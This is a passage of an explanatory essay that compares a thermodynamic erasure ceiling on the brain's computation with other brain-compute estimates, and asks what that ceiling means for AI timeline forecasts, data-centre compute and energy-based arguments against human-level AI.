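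Condon and colleagues worked out the waste for particular circuits of logic gates. The circuits must clear their inputs and all intermediate results before the next use. Each gate releases an average amount of heat that depends on its input, and the second law limits how small these amounts can be. For all the inputs that lead to the same output, the sum of 2^(−Q) can be at most 1, where Q is the average heat for each input in units of kT ln 2. When a bit is erased, Q = 1 for both 0 and 1 gives a sum of exactly 1, so lowering Q for one requires raising it for the other.

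One of their examples checks whether n random bits are all 1. A tree-shaped circuit combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. A chain combines the first two bits, then combines the result with the third bit, and so on. Both circuits use the same kinds of gate, each adjusted to its inputs as well as possible. The table applies their formulas to circuits of two sizes, with amounts in units of kT ln 2.

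| Input bits | Landauer minimum for the whole task | Extra heat from the tree | Extra heat from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.66 | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.2 |

The waste comes from erasing inputs without using the information the output carries about them. After combining two random bits, the circuit erases them separately, which releases two units of heat instead of the 1.19 that an AND operation requires. The tree does this 512 times in its first layer. In the chain, the running result is soon almost certainly 0 and carries little information, so ignoring it wastes little heat. But the chain is much slower, because it needs 1,023 steps in a row, while the tree needs ten layers of gates.

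In sorting, a different design can remove the waste altogether. Kenneth Batcher's standard network for sorting four random bits releases at least 2.09 units of heat, an eighth of a unit more than the task's minimum of 1.97. Condon and colleagues designed a circuit with extra workspace and a wider range of gates that eliminates this excess.

The minimum waste for a given circuit follows from the second law, and real gates can only waste more. The zero-waste result also assumes that engineers could build any gate the second law allows and run it infinitely slowly. Both results treat the inputs as unrelated to anything outside the circuit. Finding the best adjustment for every gate is computationally intractable in general, but sampling typical inputs gives a good approximation. None of the results implies that every circuit for a task must waste energy.

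### Six orders of magnitude

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Cannell wrote partly to refute this claim, rounding the figure to six orders of magnitude. In the LessWrong thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky argued that a synapse could not be near the thermodynamic limit because, to pass on one signal, it releases some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and moves thousands of ions, then has to pump them all back.

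The measurements of energy per signal fit his figure if a signal only requires erasing about one bit. Karlheinz Meier's estimate, for example, is 3.4 million times kT ln 2. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than erase one bit, because it stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it during learning. He estimates that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do the same work, with each transistor using at least 1 electron volt, and that including the wiring would make the energy ten times higher.

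The table compares Meier's figure with the energy needed under different assumptions about what a signal does and how the hardware works.

| Work per synaptic signal | Energy (electron volts) | Most per second on 20 watts | Meier's figure divided by this energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer minimum | 0.0185 | 6.7×10^21 | 3.4 million |
| Erasing two 8-bit inputs at the minimum | 0.30 | 4.2×10^20 | 210,000 |
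| 8-bit array multiplication at the minimum | 9.5 | 1.3×10^19 | 6,600 |
| The same, at 1 electron volt per bit | 512 | 2.4×10^17 | 120 |
| Cannell's 8-bit analog multiplication | 6,000 | 2.1×10^16 | 10 |
| Cannell's digital circuit for a whole synapse | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.06 to 0.6 |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the task and the hardware. The last row cannot be a minimum for every mechanism, because a real synapse does the same work with less energy, by Meier's figure. Cannell told Yudkowsky that he was not certain the brain is almost as efficient as physically possible, but he thinks it is a good compromise between energy, size, speed and heat.

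Another commenter objected to measuring a synapse's computation by the computation needed to simulate it. Simulating the particles of a gas might take 10^15 FLOP/s, but that doesn't mean the gas itself performs that many. If thought does not depend on every detail of a synapse's behaviour, the energy needed for the unnecessary detail is not part of the minimum energy for thought.

Cannell also makes a fair point against Yudkowsky. Reducing 10 watts by six orders of magnitude leaves 10^-5 watts. At 10^15 synaptic operations a second, that is 10^-20 joules per operation, enough to erase about three bits. An operation that had to erase more bits would need more energy, even on perfect hardware. Six orders of magnitude is a reasonable estimate of the gap only if each signal requires very little irreversible work or the ideal machine is reversible.

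The limit method requires a minimum energy that applies to every mechanism, including undiscovered ones in the brain. Cannell's figure of one electron volt applies to devices that dissipate the energy holding each bit, and his other figures apply to certain kinds of wire and multiplier. Someone confident that the brain works like these devices can lower the upper bound to about 10^20, and Cannell does use his analysis to reject claims that the brain computes many orders of magnitude more than it seems to. But that confidence has to come from biology, and the energy from one ATP molecule already gives nearly the same bound without assumptions from electronics.

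These energy requirements show how loose the upper bound is. If the brain's average useful operation uses half a million times the Landauer minimum energy, as Yudkowsky's figure suggests, the brain performs about 10^16 such operations per second.

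## How far the bound sits above other estimates of brain compute

Most estimates that do not start from energy fall between 10^12 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s, far below the erasure ceiling of 7×10^21. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a central value of 10^16, from a published range of 10^15 to 10^17. The research group AI Impacts got 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s with the communication method. It estimated how many times per second signals cross connections in the brain and compared this with the same measure for several computers.

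A few estimates come close to the bound. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard suggested counting the brain's proteins as processors, which gives about 10^21 calculations per second. Beniaguev and colleagues fitted an artificial network to a model neuron, and running one copy of that network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2×10^21 FLOP/s.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | How many times larger the ceiling is |
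|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 | 7 million to 7 billion |
| Mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | 70,000 to 700 million |
| Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3×10^17 | 23,000 to 700 million |
| Sharma, central value | 10^16 | 700,000 |
| Communication method, AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3×10^17 | 23,000 to 700,000 |
| Neural network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 | 70 to 700,000 |
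| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6.24×10^18 | 1,100 |
| Thagard's protein count | 10^21 | 7 |
| One of Beniaguev's networks per neuron | 2×10^21 | 3.5 |

Moravec and Thagard counted "calculations" of no fixed size, so their rows are rougher than the rest.

### Counting signals at synapses

The mechanistic estimate begins with the number of spikes that reach synapses each second. Carlsmith puts this at 10^13 to 10^15, multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second, but he prefers low rates because spikes take a lot of energy. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

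A computer can represent a spike's effect on the receiving neuron's voltage with one addition, or one FLOP. Eight-bit numbers are probably precise enough, since one estimate puts the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for more detail. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, allows 40 FLOP per spike for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The range is therefore

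10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s to 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The simple units in artificial networks, updated 100 times a second, would need 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The much more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers more than enough. He allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning. He expects other kinds of signal to add little, because most are slower, less precisely targeted or rarer. All these figures fit within the same range when rounded to powers of ten.

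Dividing the upper bound on bit erasures by the number of spikes arriving at synapses gives 7 million to 700 million erasures per arriving spike. An array multiplier erases at most 51,200 bits in 100 multiplications of 8-bit numbers. Even on a circuit that discards all its intermediate results, the most generous mechanistic estimate would therefore use less than a hundredth of the available erasures.

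The estimate could still be too low. If a computer had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, 100 FLOP per update would require 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Neurons in the auditory system of owls detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. If every synapse in the human brain needed updates that frequent, the total would be 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s, about the same as the bound. But such precision may be rare, and a neuron may achieve it by combining many less precise inputs.

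Carlsmith finds stronger reasons to think the estimate is too high. Many neurons seem to carry the same information, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable. One study found that about ten variables describe most of the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A computer with reliable parts might need to track only those variables.

### Scaling up from vision and language

Hans Moravec based his functional estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Moravec matched each fibre to a patch of the scene, which the retina checks for edges and movement. In his experience with robot vision, a computer needed about 100 calculations for each check. People stop seeing separate frames at about ten per second, so he estimated

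10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 checks per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina by Moravec's figures. He rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Scaling by neuron count instead would multiply the retina's figure by 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by synapse count would multiply it by 100,000 to a million. Carlsmith therefore gives a range of 10^12 to 10^15.

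Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Later researchers trained artificial networks to predict its actual output. A 2019 network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, trained on salamander retinas viewing natural images, takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. Most of that computation is in the first layer, which many output cells can share. If 2,500 cells share it, the computation per cell is about 10^7 FLOP/s, or 10^13 for the million output cells of a human retina. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, trained on primate retinas, gives about 10^14. Scaling these figures from the retina to the whole brain, by a factor of 1,000 to a million, gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

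The estimate depends heavily on how many cells share a network. Experimenters typically record 5 to 15 cells at a time, and if only ten cells shared the salamander network, the whole-brain figure could be as high as 2×10^21, nearly a third of the ceiling. Much of this computation would be wasted, because the computer would repeat the same first layer for neighbouring cells. The retina also differs from the rest of the brain in its wiring and probably changes less with experience, so Carlsmith gives these high figures little weight.

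Comparisons between image classifiers and the visual cortex give 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A compact classifier that labels ten pictures a second needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 30 million times less. The size of this multiplier depends on what fraction of the brain recognises objects and how much else that fraction does, and neither is well known. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

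All these comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, and AI systems can now do far more. Language models write working code from a description, which was one of Carlsmith's example tasks. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters to produce each token. At two FLOP per parameter and 4.5 tokens per second, roughly the pace of speech, it needs about 3×10^11 FLOP/s.

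If producing such text took one percent of the brain, the whole brain would need about 3×10^13 FLOP/s, near the bottom of the mechanistic range. The estimate would reach the erasure ceiling only if producing text took one part in 20 billion of the brain, or about five neurons. A model that reasons at length might produce 100 times as many tokens, which would raise this to only about 500 neurons. The comparison is loose because a language model doesn't do the same job as any particular part of the brain, but it is still strong evidence against figures close to the ceiling, unless other abilities take vastly more computation than language.

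In 2016, Sandberg made a similar argument against Thagard's estimate. Graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well, and he thought transcribing speech was a small part of what a brain does, but more than a hundred-billionth of it.

### Claims near and above the ceiling

Thagard's figure of 10^21 calculations per second is within the ceiling, but it seems to contain an arithmetic error. He multiplied a billion by 100 billion to get the number of proteins in the brain and gave the answer as 10^17 instead of 10^20. His total works out at 10,000 calculations per second for each of 10^17 proteins. At that rate, 10^20 proteins would perform 10^24, about 140 times the ceiling. The corrected total therefore conflicts with the bound unless the proteins compute almost reversibly.

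The original estimate of 10^21 calculations per second is easier to reconcile with the bound. At that rate, 20 watts would give each calculation 2×10^-20 joules, about seven times the Landauer minimum. The brain would have to get more than five useful calculations from each ATP molecule. No law of physics forbids this, but it would make the brain far more efficient than its known signals suggest. The same applies to two other estimates of about 10^21, one by Jack Tuszynski based on microtubules and one by Tim Dettmers that includes computation in dendrites.

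Simulating the brain's chemistry would take much more compute. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^25 FLOP/s for a simulation that tracks the chemicals involved in metabolism, and 10^27 for one that tracks the states of protein complexes. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, estimated 4×10^29 FLOP/s for a real-time molecular simulation. These figures are 1,400 to 57 million times the erasure ceiling.

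Such a simulation would not violate the bound, which limits how many bits the brain can erase using its own energy. A computer running the simulation has a separate power supply. It also uses many FLOP to calculate molecular movements that happen in the brain without being calculated, and most of that detail may not affect what the person says or does.

The 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, shows how much computation such detail can add. The original ran at about a million cycles per second. One simulation of its individual transistors ran at about 1,000 cycles per second on a computer running at a billion, so each simulated cycle took about a million real ones. Reproducing only the chip's results would take far less computation. The bound counts against the claim that matching the brain's abilities requires 10^25 FLOP/s, but a simulation of the brain's chemistry could still require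 that much.

### How one neuron became cheaper to simulate

A computer can sometimes predict when a neuron will fire without simulating the neuron in full detail. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer artificial network to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron would fire. The network needs nearly 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond, or about 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith sometimes rounds to 10^21.

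The network's creators reported that it ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed simulation. Carlsmith uses this speedup to estimate, very roughly, that running the detailed simulation for every neuron would take 10^24 FLOP/s. That is well above the erasure ceiling, but the network reproduced the neuron's behaviour accurately while staying below it.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at synapses whose effects depend on the local voltage and last relatively long. When the researchers removed these effects from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. They regarded their result as an upper limit and thought smaller networks might work even with the receptors included.

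In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters; the earlier network had used millions. Their model, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, has internal memories that fade slowly, which suits how a neuron combines signals over time. If each parameter takes about two FLOP per millisecond, the model needs 2×10^7 FLOP/s per neuron and 2×10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. This estimate is a thousandth of the earlier one, and the ceiling is about 3,500 times higher than it.

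The erasure ceiling could not have ruled out the earlier figure, which would have required each FLOP to use at most 3.4 times the Landauer minimum. That is implausible but possible. Only stricter versions of the bound exclude the figure, such as the ceiling of about 10^21 for FLOPs that erase 8 bits each. The smaller model is better evidence against it, because it does the same job with far less computation.

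Both models imitate a simulation, and nobody knows how well that simulation represents a living neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a real neuron directly by training it to do something their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of computation. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

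### The claim that the brain is within 1.26 times of the limit

The 2025 paper *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* puts the brain's energy use at 1.26 times the Landauer minimum, although its estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is about 1,100 times below the ceiling. The figures are consistent because the paper counts 128 erased bits per operation and only 3 of the brain's 20 watts. The product 128 × 20/3 × 1.26 is about 1,075, which accounts for the whole gap.

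The operation count comes from an estimate of the brain's memory. The paper simulates small clusters of neurons that settle into repeating patterns of spikes, and treats each distinguishable pattern as something the brain can store. The number of patterns depends on how precisely the brain can distinguish moments in time. For the whole brain, the paper assumes a precision of one Planck time, which it takes to be the physical limit. The Planck time is 5.4×10^-44 seconds, and a spike lasts about 10^40 times as long.

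The paper also assumes that clusters are nested in layers, with each layer reprocessing the patterns of the one below. For 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, this gives 7.48×10^18 bytes, or about 139,000 bits per synapse. That is nearly 30,000 times the 4.7 bits that a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues found a synapse can store at a minimum.

The next assumption is that the brain works through this entire memory every 50 milliseconds. Each FLOP handles three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output, so the rate is

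(7.48×10^18 × 8) / (3 × 64 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2×10^18 FLOP/s.

The table shows what happens to the comparison with the Landauer minimum when one of the assumptions changes.

| Assumption | FLOP/s | Minimum power (watts) | 3 watts divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.24×10^18 | 2.37 | 1.26 |
| Each operation erases 64 bits | 6.24×10^18 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| The paper's lowest estimate from counting spikes | 8.6×10^16 | 0.033 | 92 |
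| The paper's lower memory estimate, without nesting | 6.9×10^15 | 0.0026 | 1,150 |
| 4.7 bits of memory per synapse | 2.1×10^14 | 0.00008 | 37,000 |

An operation that turns two 64-bit numbers into one needs to erase only 64 bits, so the second row is more reasonable than the first. The estimate from counting spikes is still very high because it assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 times a second. At one spike per second, it would fall to 8.6×10^13 FLOP/s, and 3 watts would be about 92,000 times the minimum.

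The paper treats the closeness to the Landauer limit as support for its theory of how the brain computes. But at 3 watts, with 128 bits erased per operation, the limit excludes only estimates above 7.9×10^18 FLOP/s, so it cannot show which of the lower estimates is right.

### Whether the width of the gap means anything

The gap between the bound and other estimates depends on how much energy each operation uses, so by itself it does not show how much computation a machine does. A wide gap would suggest that the other estimates were too low if efficient machines always worked near the thermodynamic limit, but computer chips work far from it. An upper bound based only on the power use of a V100 chip would be a billion times too high.

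The size of the gap also depends on what counts as an operation. Sharma estimates that the brain performs about six orders of magnitude fewer operations per joule than the Landauer limit allows, but warns that the units are not strictly comparable because one FLOP involves many bit operations. If each FLOP erased 512 bits, as in an 8-bit array multiplier, the bound would be only about 1,300 times Sharma's central value of 10^16.

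Falling below the ceiling is only weak evidence that an estimate is right. The top of the mechanistic range is 70,000 times lower than the ceiling, so the true figure could be that much higher without exceeding the ceiling. The ceiling therefore gives almost no help in choosing between 10^14 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

The brain's energy use can explain why the gap is so wide. By Meier's figure, a signal at a synapse uses millions of times the Landauer minimum. If a computer can replace each signal with about one FLOP, the ceiling should be millions of times higher than the true requirement, as it is for an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. But we can't tell from energy measurements how many FLOP it takes to replace a signal. If it took a million, 10^15 signals per second would require 10^21 FLOP/s, and the ceiling would be only seven times higher than that.

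## What the bound contributes to AI forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will match people often start from a probability distribution over the computing power it will need. The erasure ceiling can remove very high figures from that distribution, but forecasters have to estimate its centre with other methods, mainly the mechanistic one.

### Trimming the upper tail

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 is required at less than 10 percent. His confidence is based partly on the views of physicists he consulted, partly on the arguments about the brain's hardware, and partly on the lower estimates from other methods. His probabilities therefore already take the bound into account, and applying it to them again would count it twice.

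Two imaginary forecasters illustrate when the ceiling matters. Ana trusts the mechanistic method, and her median is 10^15 FLOP/s, with about a two-thirds chance that the answer lies between 10^13 and 10^17. Ben doubts that neuroscientists know which details of the brain matter, and his median is 10^18, with a two-thirds chance that the answer lies between 10^14 and 10^22. Both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. To apply the ceiling, each forecaster removes all probability above 7×10^21 and scales up the rest to total 100 percent.

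| Forecast | Median (FLOP/s) | 90th percentile (FLOP/s) | Chance of more than 7×10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, without the ceiling | 10^15 | 4×10^17 | 0.03% |
| Ana, with the ceiling | 10^15 | 4×10^17 | 0 |
| Ben, without the ceiling | 10^18 | 1.3×10^23 | 17% |
| Ben, with the ceiling | 1.4×10^17 | 5×10^20 | 0 |
| Ben, 90 percent sure of the ceiling | 1.7×10^17 | 7×10^20 | 1.7% |

The ceiling makes no practical difference to Ana's forecast. It lowers Ben's 90th percentile nearly 300-fold and his median sevenfold. The last row assumes that Ben would return to his original distribution if the four premises were wrong. But if they are wrong, it is probably because the brain computes more than it seems to, so he should keep somewhat more than 1.7 percent of his probability above the ceiling.

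Jared Kaplan's view is close to Ana's. He told Open Philanthropy that most of the brain's computation is probably visible as information passing between synapses, and he thinks the true amount is so far below the ceiling that Landauer's principle hardly seems relevant. He compares the ceiling to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in the 2020 US presidential election. The world's population is about 50 times the turnout, so the turnout is a better cap. He still thinks the ceiling helps answer people who say that nobody knows how much the brain computes, and those who expect that matching the brain will take a very detailed biophysical simulation.

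### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast to use Carlsmith's work is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s. Because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain, she multiplied this by ten to get 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", a second of thinking at human speed.

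From this she estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Existing networks suggested about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per second, or 3×10^14 in total, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. Her formula for training was

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P the number of parameters, and K and α constants that describe how the amount of training data grows with P. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the system must act before it can tell whether it did well. For producing sensible English, H might be about a second. For skills that evolution shaped over whole generations, it might be years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and her median for training ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on its value.

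A ceiling on the brain's FLOP/s affects the computation needed to train a system more than the computation needed to run it, because a larger F also means a larger P. A forecaster might have allowed for 10^25 FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating the brain's metabolism. If α is 1, lowering this to 7×10^21 divides the computation for running the system by 1,400 and the computation for training it by two million.

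Strictly, the ceiling doesn't apply to F, because it limits the computation needed with the right software, and training may produce worse software. With Cotra's tenfold allowance, the highest value of F would be 7×10^22.

Cotra's model predicted transformative AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for training. She assumed about 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 200 percent. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this made effective computing power grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Putting the measured growth rates into a 2023 update of the model moves its forecast from 2043 to 2030.

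The brain estimate mattered much less. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the computation for training moves the forecast by 1.8 years, and at 10.7-fold growth by one year. For someone who had taken 10^25 FLOP/s seriously, the two-million-fold reduction would bring the date forward by about 11 years at the slower rate and six at the faster one. This substantial change would affect only the latest dates in the forecast.

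Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's model on similar grounds. Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the model but still finds it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

### The ceiling and present hardware

The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company documents to estimate the size of AI data centres. The largest by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, with the equivalent of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts an H100 as 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so the site's theoretical peak is

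1.475×10^6 × 1.979×10^15 ≈ 2.9×10^21 FLOP/s.

Colossus 2's computing capacity is nearly three times the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary, and about two-fifths of the erasure ceiling. If every 8-bit FLOP must erase 8 bits, the ceiling falls to 8.4×10^20 FLOP/s, well below Colossus 2's capacity. The site's computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts, about as much power as 62 million brains use.

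The table converts other figures in the same way. The dates and sizes of single sites other than Colossus 2 come from a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that the record size for a single site had doubled every seven months since 2024. The worldwide total comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

| Hardware | Date | Peak 8-bit FLOP/s | Percentage of 7×10^21 |
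|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 2.0×10^20 | 3 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | March 2026 | 1.4×10^21 | 20 |
| Colossus 2 | Late 2026 | 2.9×10^21 | 42 |
| Meta Hyperion (projected) | January 2028 | 7.3×10^21 | 105 |
| All AI chips in the world | January 2026 | 3.0×10^22 | 420 |

These are peak rates, which chips seldom sustain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also notes that a site may divide its chips among many jobs and users. Even so, a forecaster who accepts the ceiling can no longer argue that computers are too slow to run a system that matches the brain. One data centre is already within a factor of three of the highest figure the ceiling allows. If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, that data centre could run 2.9 million such systems.

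Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Cotra's model needs 10^16 FLOP/s, which about five H100s can supply. Its 3×10^14 parameters would take up 300 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 3,750 of them. A large data centre has that many chips, but the chips would also have to exchange data fast enough.

Training such a system would take far more computation than running it. At its peak rate, Colossus 2 would need about 110 years to perform 10^31 FLOP, the low end of Cotra's medians. But that estimate assumes the methods of 2020. If algorithms have improved by 200 percent a year since then, the same training would now take about 1/700 as much computation, or 54 days on Colossus 2. If they have improved by only 30 percent a year, as Cotra assumed, it would still take 22 years. How soon such training becomes practical depends much more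 on algorithms than on whether the brain's upper limit is 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP/s.

### Krauss's 10 terawatts

Some writers have instead argued from the brain's low power use that human-level AI would need an impossible amount of energy. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, estimated that one artificial mind would need 10 terawatts, or about half of humanity's total power use. He wrote that computing efficiency was doubling every three years, so closing the trillionfold gap with the brain would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

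Krauss did not say how much computation he thought the brain performs, so Sandberg worked backwards from the power figure. The average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4×10^20 operations per second, or 10^22 on efficient graphics chips. Of the published estimates Sandberg knew, only Paul Thagard's protein count was close to these figures. Sandberg also cited a shorter doubling time of 1.57 years, which would cut the wait from 120 years to 63.

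His more basic objection was that a machine need not work as the brain does. A computer can sort a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour because people sort using a slow, general kind of thinking. The brain's energy use shows that a system this efficient can exist, but other systems could do the same tasks with far more or far less energy.

More efficient hardware has since made Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts for one mind untenable. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, that much power would supply 2.3×10^25 FLOP/s, more than 3,000 times the erasure ceiling, and a computer running at the ceiling would draw about three gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of all AI computing at tens of gigawatts, less than a hundredth of Krauss's figure. A single chatbot query uses less energy than a 1,000-watt microwave oven uses in ten seconds, or than a brain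 uses in about eight minutes.

Krauss also thought that thinking computers would need an architecture very different from existing ones. AI systems running on ordinary digital chips now write working software and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These abilities don't refute his claim that machines would not soon rival human consciousness, but Sandberg points out that consciousness is probably irrelevant to what a machine can do.

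### The Erasi equation

A later paper extends the argument to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Stiefel and Coggan (2020), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they revised in 2023, propose an "Erasi equation", named for the energy requirement of artificial superintelligence:

E = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the brain's power, estimated at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs to do the same work, estimated at 2.7×10^14. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, assumed to be 8 million, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them, assumed to be 3. Multiplying the four gives 7.8×10^22 watts, more than 400,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A more optimistic version replaces the 8 million people with one and makes the machine 1,000 times more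 efficient, which gives 10 terawatts, about eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours to compute. Scaling up to the human brain's 10^11 neurons gives 2.7 gigawatts. This is 2.3×10^8 times the brain's 12 watts, but Stiefel and Coggan give the ratio as 9×10^8. They then multiply by 300,000 to account for the simulation's slowness, although eight hours per second is a slowdown by a factor of only about 30,000. Correcting both errors reduces the optimistic estimate from 10 terawatts to about 230 gigawatts, a fifth of US generating capacity.

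A larger problem is the assumption that AI must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of the brain. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computation, and they reject simplified neurons and clever programs as "shortcuts". By their figures, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4×10^23 FLOP/s, which is 60 times the erasure ceiling. If the four premises of the limit method hold, matching the brain cannot require that much computation. Language models are also evidence against the assumption, since they do demanding intellectual work without simulating neurons in such detail.

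The table replaces f with the measured efficiency of Colossus 2 and keeps the paper's values for G and s. It leaves out cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 percent.

| FLOP/s to match one brain | Power for one brain | Power for three times 8 million brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 watts | 100 megawatts |
| 10^15 | 430 watts | 10 gigawatts |
| 10^17 | 43 kilowatts | 1 terawatt |
| 7×10^21 | 3 gigawatts | 72,000 terawatts |

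At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the machine would draw about as much power as all the world's AI chips did in January 2026. At 10^17, it would need most of the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan would be right about present hardware if matching each brain took close to 7×10^21 FLOP/s. The upper bound doesn't rule this out, so the case against them depends on the much lower estimates from other methods and on what AI systems already do with far less compute.
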